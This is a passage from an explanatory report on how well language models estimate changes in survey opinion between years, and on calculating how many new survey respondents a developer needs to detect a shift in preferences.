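Naming the year made the estimates worse when little had changed and better when a lot had changed, though even then most pairs had at least one poor estimate. The zero in the last row is unavoidable, because one answer cannot be within 0.10 of two results that are more than 0.20 apart.

The models did worst on subjects that wars and attacks are likely to affect. For changes of 0.10 or more, they got the direction right only about half the time on democracy and social inequality, compared with 82 to 94 per cent on family and life priorities. Saha and colleagues found that such changes were harder to estimate outside Western countries, although the gap was small in one of their two survey sources.

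### Why a language model can be right about a country but miss its movement

Countries usually differ from each other more than they change in a decade. Suppose support for a policy falls from 70 to 60 per cent in one country and stays at 20 per cent in another. A language model that answers 65 for the first country and 20 for the second, whatever the year, is never more than 5 points off and ranks the countries correctly. Yet it estimates the change in the first country as zero, when support actually fell by 10 points.

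The ChronoCulture results show this pattern. Among pairs with a change of more than 0.03, each estimate was closer to its own year's result in only 9 to 15 per cent, while both were closer to the same year's result in 80 to 87 per cent. GPT-5.4 did best at 15 per cent, slightly ahead of the older GPT-4o at 11 per cent.

Surveys of real people do much better than language models. For changes between 0.10 and 0.20, the models matched each estimate to the right year in 11 to 20 per cent of pairs. If support falls from 70 to 60 per cent, two random samples of 100 people, one from each year, would both match the right year about 70 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because many ChronoCulture questions have more than two answers.

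These tests may also overstate the models' accuracy, since some of the survey results were probably in their training data. A model without access to news would have to guess how an attack last week had changed people's views. Saha and colleagues' test may also understate accuracy, because it allowed only short answers with no explanation. It does not show how well a model would do if it could search for recent polls. But if the model found a good poll, the evidence would again come from a sample of people.

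### When to collect a human sample

A developer needs a new human sample if a plausible shift in preferences would change what the AI system should do. If the system only has to follow the majority, the developer can wait for the next regular survey when 95 per cent of people preferred an option before the event, but should ask people straight away when only 55 per cent did. A language model can suggest which questions the event might affect, but the developer should not skip the sample just because the model predicts no change, since language models often predict too little change.

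Suppose the developer wants to know whether the share choosing the private phone system has fallen from 70 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). With n people before the event and n different people after it, this means

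n = 2.8² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 353 in each sample.

If the developer already has answers from 800 people, answers from 237 new people are enough, or about 190 if the old share is known almost exactly. Johnston and colleagues paid $2.50 for 21 comparisons. At that rate, paying 237 people would cost about $590.

Several things can raise these numbers:

- **Smaller shifts.** Detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent with 800 old answers takes about 4,000 new ones, because the uncertainty in the old figure now matters much more.
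- **Several questions.** Testing ten questions at once, with a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, raises the 237 to about 490.
- **Groups.** To detect the same shift separately among young people, the developer needs about as many young people as the calculation gives for the whole population, and a similar record of their earlier answers.
- **Random questions.** If 237 people each answer 20 comparisons drawn at random from 168, as in Freedman's test, each comparison gets only about 28 answers. Everyone should therefore answer the few comparisons that matter most.

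A sample large enough to detect a shift may still give only a rough estimate of its size. With 800 old answers and 237 new ones, a measured fall of 10 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points. A non-significant result doesn't show that opinion is stable, because a real fall of 10 points would go undetected one time in five with a sample of this size. If the interval includes a shift that would change what the system should do, the developer should collect more answers before deciding to keep the old model.
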